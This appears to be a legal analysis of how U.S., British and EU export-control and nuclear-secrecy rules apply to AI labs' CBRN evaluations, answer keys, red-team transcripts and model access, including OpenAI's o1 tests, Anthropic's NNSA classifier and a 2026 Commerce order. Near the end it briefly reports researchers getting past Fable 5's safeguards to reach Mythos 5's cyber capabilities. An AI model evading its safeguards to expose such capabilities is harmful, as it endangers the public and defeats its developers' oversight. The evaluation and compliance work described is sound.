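The counterargument starts with the weakness of the precedent, since one trial judge's preliminary ruling does not bind other courts. The current regulations also require the Secretary or Deputy Secretary to classify private information in writing, and the Director must consider whether knowledgeable people already know the information. Warren relied on evidence that the article was accurate and went beyond the public literature. An answer that repeats a textbook does not go beyond that literature, and a fluent but wrong answer may reveal nothing about a real weapon.

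Zhang and Henderson's warning is most convincing for a detailed, correct answer that connects facts in a way no publication has. It is weak for ordinary physics, and their claim of a "high chance" of liability for nuclear answers synthesized from public sources seems too strong given how little the case decided. A lab may not be able to tell these answers apart, because only experts with access to classified information can know whether a novel answer matches a secret design, and they may not be free to say.

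### How labs test nuclear capabilities

Classification regulations prohibit people with access to Restricted Data from confirming the classification status or technical accuracy of suspected secrets that appear in the open literature, because a confirmation can do more damage than the original text. A cleared scientist who marked a model's weapons answers right or wrong on a lab's ordinary computers could reveal secrets in much the same way.

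OpenAI kept classified information out of its nuclear and radiological tests of the o1 model. The *o1 System Card* (2024) describes the test material as "unclassified but potentially sensitive information". Nine outside experts questioned a version of the model that OpenAI had not trained to refuse. OpenAI also used 87 multiple-choice questions that required expert and tacit knowledge, on subjects ranging from radiological exposure to enrichment technology. Jake Hecla, a nuclear security fellow at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote the questions. OpenAI reported that o1 scored 70 percent with its safeguards in place.

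"Unclassified" describes the material OpenAI put into the tests. It leaves open what a model without refusals might write in a long conversation with a specialist, and whether Part 810 covers an unpublished question about enrichment. Because the tests use only unclassified material, a model could do well on the 87 questions without having any information about the secret steps in making a weapon, or do badly and still have information the questions don't cover. The card describes a model from December 2024, so it is not evidence of how OpenAI tests its models now.

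Anthropic took its model to the government instead. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. Marina Favaro of Anthropic later told WIRED that the NNSA had since tested successive Claude models in its own secure cloud and sent feedback (remarks reproduced in Briefly's *Anthropic Has a Plan*).

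This arrangement lets people who know the secrets judge the answers without showing the secrets to the lab. After a year of testing, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of indicators for telling a worrying conversation about weapons from a harmless one about energy, medicine or policy. According to Anthropic's *Nuclear Safeguards for AI*, the agency wrote the list at a classification level that allowed the company's team to receive it. The team used the list to build a classifier that flags conversations for possible misuse.

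Anthropic tested the classifier on more than 300 synthetic prompts instead of users' conversations, and the NNSA checked the classifier's verdicts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear weapons*. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that the classifier was 96 percent accurate in testing. If that figure came from those prompts, the classifier got about a dozen of them wrong. Real users write less predictably than test designers, so accuracy in use could be lower, though Anthropic said early data from real conversations were encouraging.

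Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research and policy organization, calls the promise that Claude will not help build a bomb "security theater". She argues in the institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan* that a model is only as good as its training data, so the classifier is moot if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. This is a strong objection to any suggestion that the classifier guards secrets stored in the model, but a weaker one to using it to detect people seeking help with a weapon, since a model might also help them with public information.

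Outsiders cannot settle the dispute because they have not seen the NNSA's questions, Claude's answers or the full list of indicators. They can read what Anthropic has published and try their own harmless prompts, but neither would show whether Claude ever produced accurate secret information. Readers can examine the methods and scores OpenAI reported for its tests, but they have to take the company's word that the material was unclassified.

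The partnership offers labs a way to share safeguards without sharing the most sensitive evaluation data. In *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership*, Anthropic said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could build similar safeguards with the NNSA. Forum members can probably share a description of the method, but sharing the list of indicators would need the NNSA's agreement, and any classified transcripts would have to stay with people authorized to read them.

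## When published information is free of control

Even when a file matches an entry on the ITAR or EAR lists, some or all of it may be uncontrolled because the same information is already public. Test writers draw heavily on journals and textbooks, so for many benchmarks this exclusion matters more than any license. The State and Commerce Departments define public information differently, and a lab has to use the definition from the regime that covers the file. Information about a weaponized strain, for example, has to meet the State Department's definition even if it would easily meet Commerce's.

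### Two definitions of "public"

The ITAR exclude information in the "public domain", a term unrelated to copyright here. Section 120.34, which Stony Brook University reproduces, covers information that is published and generally accessible through one of eight routes, including bookstores, public libraries, patents and subscriptions open to anyone. The EAR exclude "published" information, which eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* defines as unclassified technology or software available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". The EAR section lists routes only as examples, so others can count.

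| | ITAR | EAR |
|---|---|---|
| Public website | Not on the list by name; public release "in any form" needs government approval | Counts |
| Open conference | Counts if it takes place in the United States | Counts anywhere |
| Draft or dataset sent to co-authors or editors | No provision | Counts if the sender intends to make it public once accepted |
| Fundamental research | Only at accredited U.S. institutions of higher learning | Any organization that intends to publish the results |
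| Teaching | General principles "commonly taught" in schools and universities | Instruction in an academic institution's catalog courses and teaching laboratories |

Both regimes also exclude fundamental research, meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. An AI company is not an accredited university, so it cannot use the ITAR exclusion for its own work. A university partner can, unless its researchers accept restrictions on publishing the results.

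The EAR version of the fundamental research exclusion, in section 734.8, does not require the research to take place at a university. A company's safety team can qualify if it intends to publish and has not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. The exclusion covers what the research produces, so controlled information supplied at the start stays controlled. A result also loses the exclusion if the company decides to keep it proprietary. A lab that plans to publish its scores but keep its answer key private can therefore use the exclusion only for the scores, which are normally uncontrolled already.

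The ITAR and the EAR also treat basic science differently. The ITAR's exclusion for general principles, in eCFR's *§ 120.33 Technical data*, applies no matter where someone learned them. The EAR have no equivalent exclusion, and their teaching exclusion depends on where the instruction happens, so a company's in-house course does not qualify. A textbook principle is still usually free of EAR control because it is published and is not "required" to make a listed item.

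### Where the definitions give different answers

Suppose an American lab and a British university are writing a benchmark together and intend to publish all of it. The EAR's rule on submissions specifically mentions a "computer-readable dataset" and covers foreign co-authors. If the questions concern an unmodified pathogen, the lab can send its draft to Britain without a license. If they contain technical data about a nerve agent, the ITAR apply, and the intention to publish does not exempt the draft. The EAR rule covers only material the lab intends to publish, so a lab that holds back half the questions for future tests cannot use the rule to send that half.

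A talk at an open conference in Geneva makes information public under the EAR, but the ITAR's provision for conferences covers only those held in the United States.

The EAR can also be the stricter regime. If a bookstore sells a manual to anyone who promises not to pass it on, the sale fits the ITAR's list, but the promise is probably a restriction on "further dissemination" under the EAR. The EAR also control some encryption software, and machine-ready files for producing firearms, even after someone posts them online. Neither exception covers chemical or biological information.

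It is less clear whether ordinary web pages count as public domain under the ITAR, whose list of qualifying sources mentions second-class mail but not the internet. The University of Washington's *Public Domain (ITAR)* counts websites with no access controls. However, the Department of State's proposed rule, *International Traffic in Arms* (2015), called the list "unnecessarily limiting" and proposed adding public websites, which suggests that the existing text does not clearly cover them. A lab that relies on a web page for an ITAR-related answer should look for the same information in a journal, a patent or a public library.

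### Why posting a file may not free it

Under the EAR, a lab can remove its own unclassified information from control by posting it where anyone can read and share it. Oddly, a lab might therefore need a license to show an unpublished production method to one South African colleague, but not to publish it to the whole world. Even after publication, sanctions can restrict sending the information to some countries, and the EAR separately prohibit U.S. persons from knowingly supporting weapons programs. Information that is free of export control can still be dangerous, so no safety team should publish a hazardous answer key just to avoid licensing.

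In its 2015 proposal, the State Department said that anyone who wants to make technical data public must first get approval from the department, the Defense Department's Office of Security Review, or another official with authority to allow the release. Technical data posted without approval stay under the ITAR. The department proposed to penalize people who spread such data further, but only if they knew that the original release was unauthorized.

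The department described the approval requirement as existing law. Critics can point out that the current list mentions approval for only one of its eight routes, and that a book already on sale qualifies under another without any approval. The department answers that putting technical data into the book was a release that needed authorization. Export Law Blog ridiculed the proposed definition as the work of people who barely knew the internet.

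The proposal never became the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security adopted its own definition of "published" in June 2016 and acknowledged in *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* that the two agencies had harmonized only some of their terms. The State Department's September 2025 agenda had ten planned ITAR rules, and none of those listed in Stagg's *Trump Administration Publishes List of Planned ITAR Changes* (2025) would redefine the public domain. The department has since sought comments, due by November 30, 2026, on the Munitions List and "related definitions", according to PolicyRisk's *State Department Offers Slimmer Paperwork for Arms Deals*. That review could reopen the question of how to define the public domain.

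Until then, the 2015 notice is evidence of how the agency interprets its rules, and a lab should get approval before posting its own technical data. Citing someone else's journal article is less risky, unless the lab knows that the article was released without authorization.

### The Dutch license for the H5N1 paper

In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam created a form of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets. The team submitted a paper to the American journal *Science*, while *Nature* was considering a related paper by Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group. A U.S. advisory board first recommended leaving out experimental details, but in March 2012 it supported publishing revised versions of both papers. The Dutch government then insisted that Fouchier needed an export license before sending his revised manuscript to the United States.

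Fouchier considered this a restriction on academic publishing and at first threatened to send the paper without a license. Erasmus eventually applied for one under protest. The government granted the license in April 2012, and *Science* published the paper in June.

The European Union's dual-use regulation exempted information in the public domain and basic scientific research, and Erasmus relied on both exemptions in court. In 2013 a Dutch district court ruled for the government. It held that the work was not basic research under the regulation because it had a practical aim, and that using published methods did not put the team's new results in the public domain. An appeals court set the ruling aside in 2015 on procedural grounds, without deciding whether Fouchier had needed the license.

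American dual-use rules at the time were different. In *15 C.F.R. Supplement No. 1 to Part 734*, BIS told a scientist who wanted to send a paper on controlled research to a foreign journal that no license was needed, because the planned publication would make the results public. The answer would change if an employer or sponsor restricted publication. The Dutch government considered the manuscript still unpublished when it crossed the border, whatever its author intended. A European evaluator working with an American lab therefore cannot assume that the EAR's rule on drafts protects its side of the exchange.

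The board originally recommended that the journals print shortened papers and that vetted scientists receive the missing details privately. Those details would have remained unpublished, so they would not have had the legal protection that full publication provides under the EAR. Many safety specialists prefer this kind of limited distribution for hazardous information, but labs that share an answer key only with a trusted network give up the same protection.

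### The free-speech objection

A rule that requires government approval before publication is a prior restraint, which American courts rarely allow. In 1978 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised the White House that the ITAR were unconstitutional insofar as they required private scientists to get approval before disclosing ideas about cryptography.

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics graduate student at Berkeley, sued the government in 1995 because the State Department had classified his encryption program as a munition, which meant he needed a license to publish it. The government argued that it was regulating what the code could make a computer do, not suppressing ideas. During the case, it moved most encryption software to the Commerce Department's list but kept tight control of publication. The Code of Federal Regulations (2001) excluded the transferred software from BIS's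 general guidance on publishing.

In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled two to one for Bernstein. The majority held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, and that the licensing rules gave officials too much discretion without firm deadlines or adequate court review. The full court agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the opinion. The government relaxed its encryption rules in 2000, and the case ended without a binding appellate decision.

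*Defense Distributed* concerned files for 3D-printing a pistol. In 2013 the State Department told the Texas group that had posted the files to take them offline. The group sued in 2015, a month before the department published its proposed definition. The government argued that the files directed machines to make weapons, that its rules targeted foreign access and not any viewpoint, and that nobody could recall the files once foreigners had copied them. In 2016 the Fifth Circuit voted two to one against blocking enforcement while the case continued. It relied on the risk of permanent harm to national security and did not decide whether the rules violated the First Amendment. The department settled in 2018, states sued to stop the settlement, and in 2020 Commerce wrote the exception for machine-ready gun files into the EAR.

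The government's argument about function is weaker for an answer key. A computer can run source code and a printer can follow a gun file, but a person has to read and understand a written answer before acting on it. A lab that wants to publish an answer key could therefore have a better speech claim than Bernstein or Defense Distributed. The government could reply that a mass-casualty weapon would do much more damage than a pistol. A judge accepted similar reasoning when he stopped *The Progressive* from publishing its hydrogen bomb article.

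These cases are less helpful to labs that exchange files privately. In *United States v. Chi Mak* (2012), the Ninth Circuit rejected a First Amendment challenge from an engineer convicted of trying to send naval technical data to China. A First Amendment objection is most useful to a lab that wants to publish and cannot get an answer from DDTC, because some ITAR decisions still have no deadline, a problem that troubled the *Bernstein* majority.

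### A private question set from open papers

If a lab writes 200 questions, takes every fact in the questions and answers from open journals, and keeps the set private so that models cannot train on it, the facts remain uncontrolled because they are still in the public literature. Bloomfield and colleagues write that confidential test results generally do not qualify for the exclusions, and they are right about results that appear nowhere else. By keeping the set private, the lab loses the exclusion only for information in the set that is not already published.

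Information that an expert adds to published material is easy to overlook. An expert might correct a published method or note which of two conflicting papers is right, and either comment is new information. The lab should record a source for every answer and check that the source contains the whole answer, since a paper that reports a result may leave out the procedure. For an ITAR subject, the source also has to be of a kind that the ITAR lists as public domain.

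### A compilation that adds selection and order

It is harder to tell whether export controls cover a set that arranges published facts in a useful way. The rules for nuclear secrets allow officials to classify a compilation of unclassified facts, but neither the ITAR nor the EAR has a similar general rule for unclassified information. Under both, the arrangement matters only if it conveys controlled information itself.

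A reviewer can test whether arranging published material adds anything to it by setting aside everything in the cited papers and asking what remains. If the lab only sorted the questions by topic or difficulty, nothing of substance remains. But if the order shows which published technique to use at each stage of producing a listed pathogen, and no paper gives that sequence, the lab has added a plan that a government lawyer could call development technology. The Dutch court's treatment of published methods supports this approach, though its ruling was later annulled and never bound American agencies.

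The EAR's "required" test limits the government's argument. A sequence that works equally well for harmless organisms is not peculiarly responsible for producing the listed one, so it should be uncontrolled even if nobody has published it. This reasoning is less secure under the ITAR, which do not define "required". In 2015 the Department of State proposed using the EAR's definition and releasing from control any information identical to that used in a non-defense product already in production. The department did not adopt these changes, so a lab can cite them as reasonable interpretations but cannot rely on them.

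Shuffling the questions can remove a sequence that serves no testing purpose. An answer that explains how to combine the techniques still needs its own review, because shuffling doesn't change its content.

### A model answer that combines scattered facts

Red-teamers look for answers that do more than repeat a source. Writers from the Law Reform Institute argue in Just Security that such an answer can be controlled even if the model learned only from public texts. Some of their claims have more support than others. Their starting point is sound, since neither regime's definition requires a human author.

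The writers next claim that a model can produce information that no single source contains, and they quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who described such models as "a reasoning engine, not a fact database". Models can produce new results, and by late 2026 they had proved theorems that nobody had proved before. But being absent from any single source is too low a standard. If one paper contains fact A and another contains fact B, both facts are public, and an answer that places them side by side may add nothing. The answer adds something if it correctly explains that A solves a problem with B, a connection that no publication has made.

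Training data from an open website may count as published under the EAR without being in the public domain under the ITAR. A model's answer on a subject covered by the ITAR could therefore be controlled even if it only repeats a web page.

The paper argues that a public model does not publish everything it generates, because each reply goes to one user and the exclusions require information to be available to the public at large. A lab could respond that anyone may ask the same question. This has some force if the model reliably gives everyone the same answer, but replies vary, and a red-teamer may need dozens of turns or a version of the model without safeguards. Most red-team transcripts therefore do not count as published.

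These claims show only that the exclusions may not apply. An answer is controlled only if it is also information "required" for a listed item. Many answers probably fail that test because they contain only general biology or get the critical step wrong. The ITAR's exclusion for general principles covers much of the same material, but not a specific procedure for a nerve agent.

The institute's trial is weak evidence that models create controlled information out of public facts, because the article does not explain how the expert established that the same information was not already in the public domain.

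The argument therefore holds for the few answers that are correct, are specific to a listed item, and contain a step that no qualifying source discloses. These are also the answers an evaluation most needs to find. A lab that gets one should search the literature before sharing it with a foreign person. A source that gives the same step can show that the answer is already published, but a failed search proves little, since the searcher may have missed the right journal. After a failed search, the lab should treat the answer as unpublished and classify it like an expert's answer key.

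### Releasing a benchmark or a model

Once a lab posts a benchmark's questions and answers without restrictions, the whole set counts as published under the EAR, including anything useful in how the items were selected or ordered. The release does not excuse an earlier unauthorized transfer, and it does not cover any portion the lab holds back or transcripts from later tests.

Whether an evaluation set counts as published also depends on the terms of release. Some developers make users request access and promise not to repost the questions, which helps keep the questions out of training data. A lab that approves each request has not made the set available to the public, and the promise restricts further dissemination. Under the ITAR, even unrestricted posting may not free technical data from control, so the lab needs to remove such data or get approval before posting. WMDP, a public benchmark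 of proxy questions, was screened for sensitive and export-controlled information before release.

Open release can also free a model's weights from the EAR. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have controlled certain closed weights, but it excluded publicly released ones, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* explains. Commerce never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026 through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

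Closed models do not have the protection given to published information. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, including those in the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Commerce lifted the restrictions on June 30 (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

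Publishing a model's weights does not clearly publish every answer the model could give. A lab could argue that it does, because anyone can download the weights and, with the same prompt and settings, reproduce an answer exactly. This argument is stronger for an open model than for a hosted one, whose owner can change it or cut off access. But nobody can read a procedure directly from the weights. A user has to know what to ask, and the prompt that produced the answer may exist only in the lab's private files. The institute's analysis does not cover open-weight models. A lab that tests an open model should therefore review the transcript as a separate, unpublished document, even though anyone can download the model.

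## Which people and places count as an export

Once a lab knows that a file is controlled and unpublished, it must check who will see it and where they will be. BIS's *Export*, section 734.13 of the EAR, covers both transfers abroad and deemed exports. Section 120.50 of the ITAR, which the legal database Lexaris reproduces, does the same for technical data. Under either rule, carrying a file abroad on a laptop is an export, just as emailing it there is.

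### What counts as a release

Under both regimes, a release happens when a foreign person inspects something that reveals controlled information, or when someone discusses that information with them in speech or writing. In an evaluation, this could happen when a foreign person opens an answer key to grade responses, reads a transcript over a tester's shoulder, or hears a tester describe a model's answer at lunch.

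The EAR and the ITAR treat passwords and decryption keys differently. The EAR require authorization to share one if the sender knows that an unauthorized release will result, according to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*. The ITAR require authorization whenever it could let a foreign person view unencrypted technical data. A lab that gives a Canadian engineer the password to a folder of ITAR technical data without authorization may therefore violate the ITAR even if she never opens the folder. The engineers who maintain the storage system need the same check as the people who read the files.

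The deemed export rule covers even short-term visitors such as tourists, according to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*. Someone who has worked in California for ten years on temporary visas is still a foreign person. Export law doesn't require labs to limit sensitive work to citizens, and excluding green card holders or refugees could violate federal rules against employment discrimination.

### People with more than one nationality

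The EAR treat a release as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The ITAR treat it as an export to every country where the person has ever held citizenship or now holds permanent residency.

Suppose a virologist in Toronto used to be a Chinese citizen and is now only a Canadian citizen. Under the EAR, a lab that shows her a file exports it to Canada. Under the ITAR, the lab exports it to both Canada and China, because her former citizenship counts, though her birthplace alone would not. The State Department's policy is to deny licenses for China.

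The EAR's rule can also work against someone from an allied country. A British citizen who later becomes a permanent resident of South Africa counts as South African, because BIS generally goes by the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. A lab therefore needs to ask when each employee obtained each one, and for ITAR data it also needs to ask about citizenships the employee has given up.

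During the rulemaking on defense trade with Australia and the United Kingdom, one company asked the government to align the two rules. The State Department replied in the Federal Register (2024) that the ITAR cover more sensitive items and may therefore be stricter.

### *United States v. Roth*

Disclosing technical data to a foreign student can be a crime. John Reece Roth, an emeritus professor at the University of Tennessee, worked on an Air Force project that used plasma devices to control the flight of military drones. He let two graduate students, one from China and one from Iran, work with technical data from the project. He also took project documents to China. A jury convicted him in 2008, and he received a four-year prison sentence.

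In 2011 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld Roth's conviction. It held that the government had to prove only that he knew his conduct was unlawful, not, as he had argued, that he knew the data were on the Munitions List. The university's export control officer had warned him, which was strong evidence that he knew his conduct was unlawful.

Roth made the disclosures to the students in Tennessee, so the case shows that prosecutors will use the deemed export rule and that juries will convict under it. It is a poor guide to how a court would treat an honest mistake. A researcher who misclassifies an answer key and shows it to a British colleague probably lacks the intent required for a criminal conviction, although the lab could still owe a civil penalty. The researcher's position would be much closer to Roth's if the lab's lawyer had said not to share it.

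### Two files and five recipients

Suppose an American lab has two unpublished answer keys. One, controlled under the EAR, explains how to produce an unmodified pathogen on the Commerce Control List, and BIS requires no license to send that technology to Australia Group members. The other, controlled under the ITAR, concerns a weaponized strain in Category XIV of the Munitions List. Each foreign employee has held only one citizenship and has no permanent residency elsewhere. The lab has no reason to suspect a prohibited use.

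| Recipient | EAR file | ITAR file |
|---|---|---|
| U.S. permanent resident in San Francisco | No export, because the recipient is a U.S. person in the United States (§ 734.18) | No export, for the same reason (§ 120.54) |
| Canadian employee in San Francisco | Deemed export to Canada; no license, because Canada is in the Australia Group (§§ 734.13, 742.2) | Deemed export to Canada; needs DDTC authorization, because the Canadian exemption excludes biological agents (§§ 120.50, 126.5) |
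| Indian employee in San Francisco | Deemed export to India; no license, because India is also in the Australia Group (§§ 734.13, 742.2) | Deemed export to India; needs DDTC authorization, because the ITAR have no country exemption for India (§ 120.50) |
| London office | Export to the United Kingdom; no license, but the office has to check staff of other nationalities (§§ 734.13, 734.20) | Export to the United Kingdom; needs DDTC authorization, because the British exemption excludes this data (§§ 120.50, 126.7) |
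| UK government tester | Export to the United Kingdom; no license (§§ 734.13, 742.2) | Export to a foreign government; needs DDTC authorization, because the same exclusion applies (§§ 120.50, 120.63, 126.7) |

The permanent resident can read both files in San Francisco but cannot simply take them on a visit to their home country, because carrying them out of the U.S. is an export no matter who does it. The ITAR have a separate exemption for some U.S. persons working abroad, which the lab should check before the trip. The answers for the UK tester would be the same during a visit to California, because a foreign government and its agencies are foreign persons wherever they are.

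### Why Australia Group countries get easier treatment

Each entry on the Commerce Control List gives one or more reasons for control. BIS's *Control Policy* describes those reasons, and the Country Chart shows which destinations require a license for each one. Many chemical and biological items need no license under the chart when they are exported to members of the Australia Group. Because members share control lists, a British recipient sending the file on will usually face a similar control at home.

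Bloomfield and colleagues write that this treatment covers "certain biological technologies", so a lab has to look up the technology entry for its own file. Older guides can mislead because the EAR required a license to send pathogen technology even to Canada until December 2023, when BIS removed that requirement for many pathogens and toxins if the destination is a member country.

Australia Group membership differs from the usual list of American allies. India joined in 2018, so the Indian and Canadian employees get the same answer for the EAR file. Israel and Singapore, which both have many AI researchers, are not members, and neither is China. BIS's *Export Control Revisions for Australia, United Kingdom, United States* (2024) removed certain other license requirements for Australia and the United Kingdom, but a lab sharing pathogen technology with London will mostly depend on the Australia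 Group rule.

The rule also removes only one reason for needing a license. If a recipient in Ottawa is on a U.S. restricted-party list, for example, the lab needs a license even though Canada is a member.

### Why the ITAR exemptions rarely help

The ITAR's exemptions for Canada, the United Kingdom and Australia do not cover controlled information about biological agents. A chart in the Code of Federal Regulations (2021) lists the exclusions for the Canadian exemption and two older treaty exemptions. If any row excludes an item, the exemption is unavailable for that item, even if another row seems to allow it.

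The newest exemption, section 126.7, followed from AUKUS, the security partnership between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. It removes the license requirement for transfers between approved parties in those countries. An American lab would have to register with DDTC to use it. A British company has to enroll as an Authorized User, and more than 700 British and Australian entities had done so by December 2025, according to the State Department. The department's final rule that month made British national government departments eligible without enrolling. The AI Security Institute is part of such a department, so it now qualifies as a recipient.

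However, the regulations' Excluded Technology List includes Category XIV's main chemical and biological agent entries and directly related technical data. The institute can therefore receive many defense articles without a license, but not the weaponized-strain answer key. The list omits some other Category XIV entries, so a lab with data on protective equipment, for example, should check before assuming it needs a license.

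The State Department has said only that the technologies on the list warrant continued review. A likely explanation is that the three governments designed the exemption for trade in submarines, missiles and similar equipment. All three have renounced biological weapons, so their defense industries lose little if this data still requires a license. The requirement is a greater burden on AI evaluators, whom the drafters probably did not have in mind.

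The delay may be shorter for Britain and Australia than for other countries. The department found that the list ruled out about 18 percent of British and Australian license requests in a sample period, and it processed those requests in 16.6 days on average. Few of them are likely to have involved biological data, so an AI lab's request may take longer.

### After the file reaches London

U.S. controls still apply to the EAR file in Britain, so emailing it from the London office to Paris is a re-export to France. If a London employee shows it to a South African colleague in the same office, that is a deemed re-export to South Africa.

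Under the EAR, the office can share the EAR file with its own staff in several ways. The office needs no further authorization if the lab could have sent the file to the employee's country without a license, so an Indian national in London can read it. The South African colleague would need either to hold a British security clearance, or to sign a nondisclosure agreement and pass screening for close ties to a group of arms-embargoed countries that includes China and Russia. The office also needs procedures to prevent diversion, and it must keep the screening records for at least five years.

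The clearance and screening options cover only permanent and regular employees. A contractor can qualify only by working full time and exclusively for the office under its direction. A freelance virologist who grades answers for three labs does not qualify, and many of the specialists labs want to consult probably work this way.

The office must first be an authorized recipient of the ITAR file. eCFR's *Exemptions regarding intra-company, intra-organization, and intra-governmental transfers to employees* then allows it to share unclassified technical data with regular employees who are nationals exclusively of NATO or European Union countries, Australia, Japan, New Zealand or Switzerland. These employees must be in one of those countries or the United States, and generally must sign a nondisclosure agreement. India is not on the list, so an Indian employee needs another route, such as the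 clearance or screening process that the same section provides where domestic law prevents the employer from applying the nationality test. Passing the file from the office to the AI Security Institute would be a separate "retransfer" under the ITAR, even though both are in London.

If the London team writes a new answer key that draws on the American one, the EAR may still cover it. For most destinations, a foreign document falls outside the EAR if controlled U.S. technology makes up 25 percent or less of its value. The limit is 10 percent for the most heavily sanctioned countries. Before relying on either figure for technology, the office must file a one-time report with BIS. The rule suits commercial products better than answer keys, which nobody sells, so any estimate of each part's value will be rough. The ITAR have no such threshold.

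A British expert's own work can come under U.S. control too, once it is in the United States. If the expert writes an answer key in London and emails it to a lab in San Francisco, the lab is exporting when it sends an edited copy back.

### What British and EU law add

BIS warns that complying with the EAR does not relieve anyone of obligations under foreign law. A file sent from London may therefore need both American and British authorization.

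The main British rules are in the Export Control Order 2008 and a version of the EU's earlier dual-use regulation that the United Kingdom kept after Brexit. They require a license to send listed technology out of the country, including by email. This applies even when the London office returns an annotated answer key to its parent company in San Francisco. General licenses cover many dual-use exports to the United States and other close allies, but they exclude some sensitive items and usually require the office to register first.

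British law has no general deemed export rule, so the London office can normally show a listed file to an Indian or South African colleague in the building without a license. The main exception is for transfers connected to weapons of mass destruction. A person may need a license even to pass technology to someone inside the United Kingdom if they know it is intended for such a weapon outside the country, or if the government has told them of that risk. The office's American parent still has to comply with the U.S. rules on nationality, so a conversation that British law does not regulate can still be a deemed re-export under American law.

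EU Regulation 2021/821 governs dual-use exports from an office in Paris or Dublin. It requires authorization to send listed technology outside the EU, and making the technology available electronically to someone outside the EU also counts as an export. A file on a Paris server that a colleague in California can open may therefore be an export even if nobody emails it. London has also counted as outside the EU since Brexit. Most transfers between EU countries need no authorization, but transfers of a short list of the most sensitive items do.

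A general authorization covers many exports to the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and several other countries, with exclusions that the lab has to check. The EU regulation can also cover unlisted technology if the exporter knows, or has been told by the authorities, that the technology may be intended for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Similar conditions apply to technical assistance, including help given to a visitor from outside the EU. This is the regulation's closest equivalent to the American deemed export rule, but it depends on what the help is for. Each member state's own law covers military technology.

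A file sent from San Francisco to London, then to Paris and back to San Francisco can be an American export, a British export and an EU export in turn. If it is an ordinary file subject to the EAR and moves only between Australia Group countries, most of these steps will probably need only a general license or no license. The lab still has to check each step, and the exporter is usually the office that sends the file.

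### Encrypted storage and cloud services

A lab can keep an encrypted copy of a controlled file on a foreign server without making an export. The EAR's rule is in section 734.18 and the ITAR's is in section 120.54, which eCFR publishes. Both require the following:

- The information is unclassified.
- The encryption is end-to-end, so that the data stay encrypted from the sender, or the sender's own secure network in the same country, to the intended recipient.
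- The sender gives no third party the means to decrypt the data.
- The encryption meets a recognized U.S. government standard or an equally strong one. The ITAR accept other methods that are at least comparable to 128-bit AES, a common standard.
- Nobody intentionally stores the data in an arms-embargoed country. The ITAR also prohibit sending the data to or from such a country.

A German technician who maintains a server in Frankfurt can handle the encrypted file without receiving an export, because access to properly encrypted data is not a release under either regime. If the lab gives the technician the key, the exclusion no longer applies.

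Many ordinary cloud services do not qualify for the end-to-end encryption carveout because the provider holds a key and can decrypt customers' files. Export Compliance Daily's *Exporters Should Be Very Careful of Misusing New End-to-End Encryption Carveout* (2020) quotes Ryan Heidorn, a cybersecurity compliance specialist, as saying that true end-to-end encryption is "probably more difficult than you'd think". Services have since improved, but the legal test has not been relaxed.

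A bigger limitation for AI evaluations is that the server normally has to decrypt a prompt before the model can answer it, and the answer starts out as readable text. The lab can store a properly encrypted answer key in Dublin without making an export, but running the benchmark on servers there probably sends readable technology to Ireland. That needs no license for the EAR file in the table, since Ireland is in the Australia Group, but it needs authorization for the ITAR file. Cloud providers sometimes move work between regions automatically, so the lab should fix the servers' location before the test starts.

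Researchers can also make an export while traveling. Under the ITAR, using a password to decrypt technical data outside the United States is a release. Unless an exemption applies, even an American who decrypts a file of technical data and reads it alone in a London hotel has made an export.

### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

In June 2026, the Commerce Department applied these rules to AI model access when it restricted Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The government was concerned about hacking, not CBRN data. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, researchers, reportedly at Amazon, had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards to the cyber capabilities of Mythos 5, the more powerful model underneath. Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw was.

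On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed an "is informed" letter to Anthropic, a private notice telling a company that it needs a license for particular transfers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that Commerce had often sent chip companies such letters about particular customers in China, but never one this broad. The license requirement covered even Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, which helps explain why it disabled both models for everyone.

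A second letter on June 26 exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. In return for the full withdrawal on June 30, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government and help develop standards for future models. It also changed its privacy policy to say it may collect information about users' citizenship and nationality.

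The letter treated remote access to a model as a release. Mayer Brown's lawyers object that BIS had taken the opposite position in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website. Those opinions said that using software over the internet is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Congress was also considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which would be unnecessary if BIS already had it. The letter also did not identify any item that the models were "required" to develop, produce or use, although the EAR's definition of technology depends on that word.

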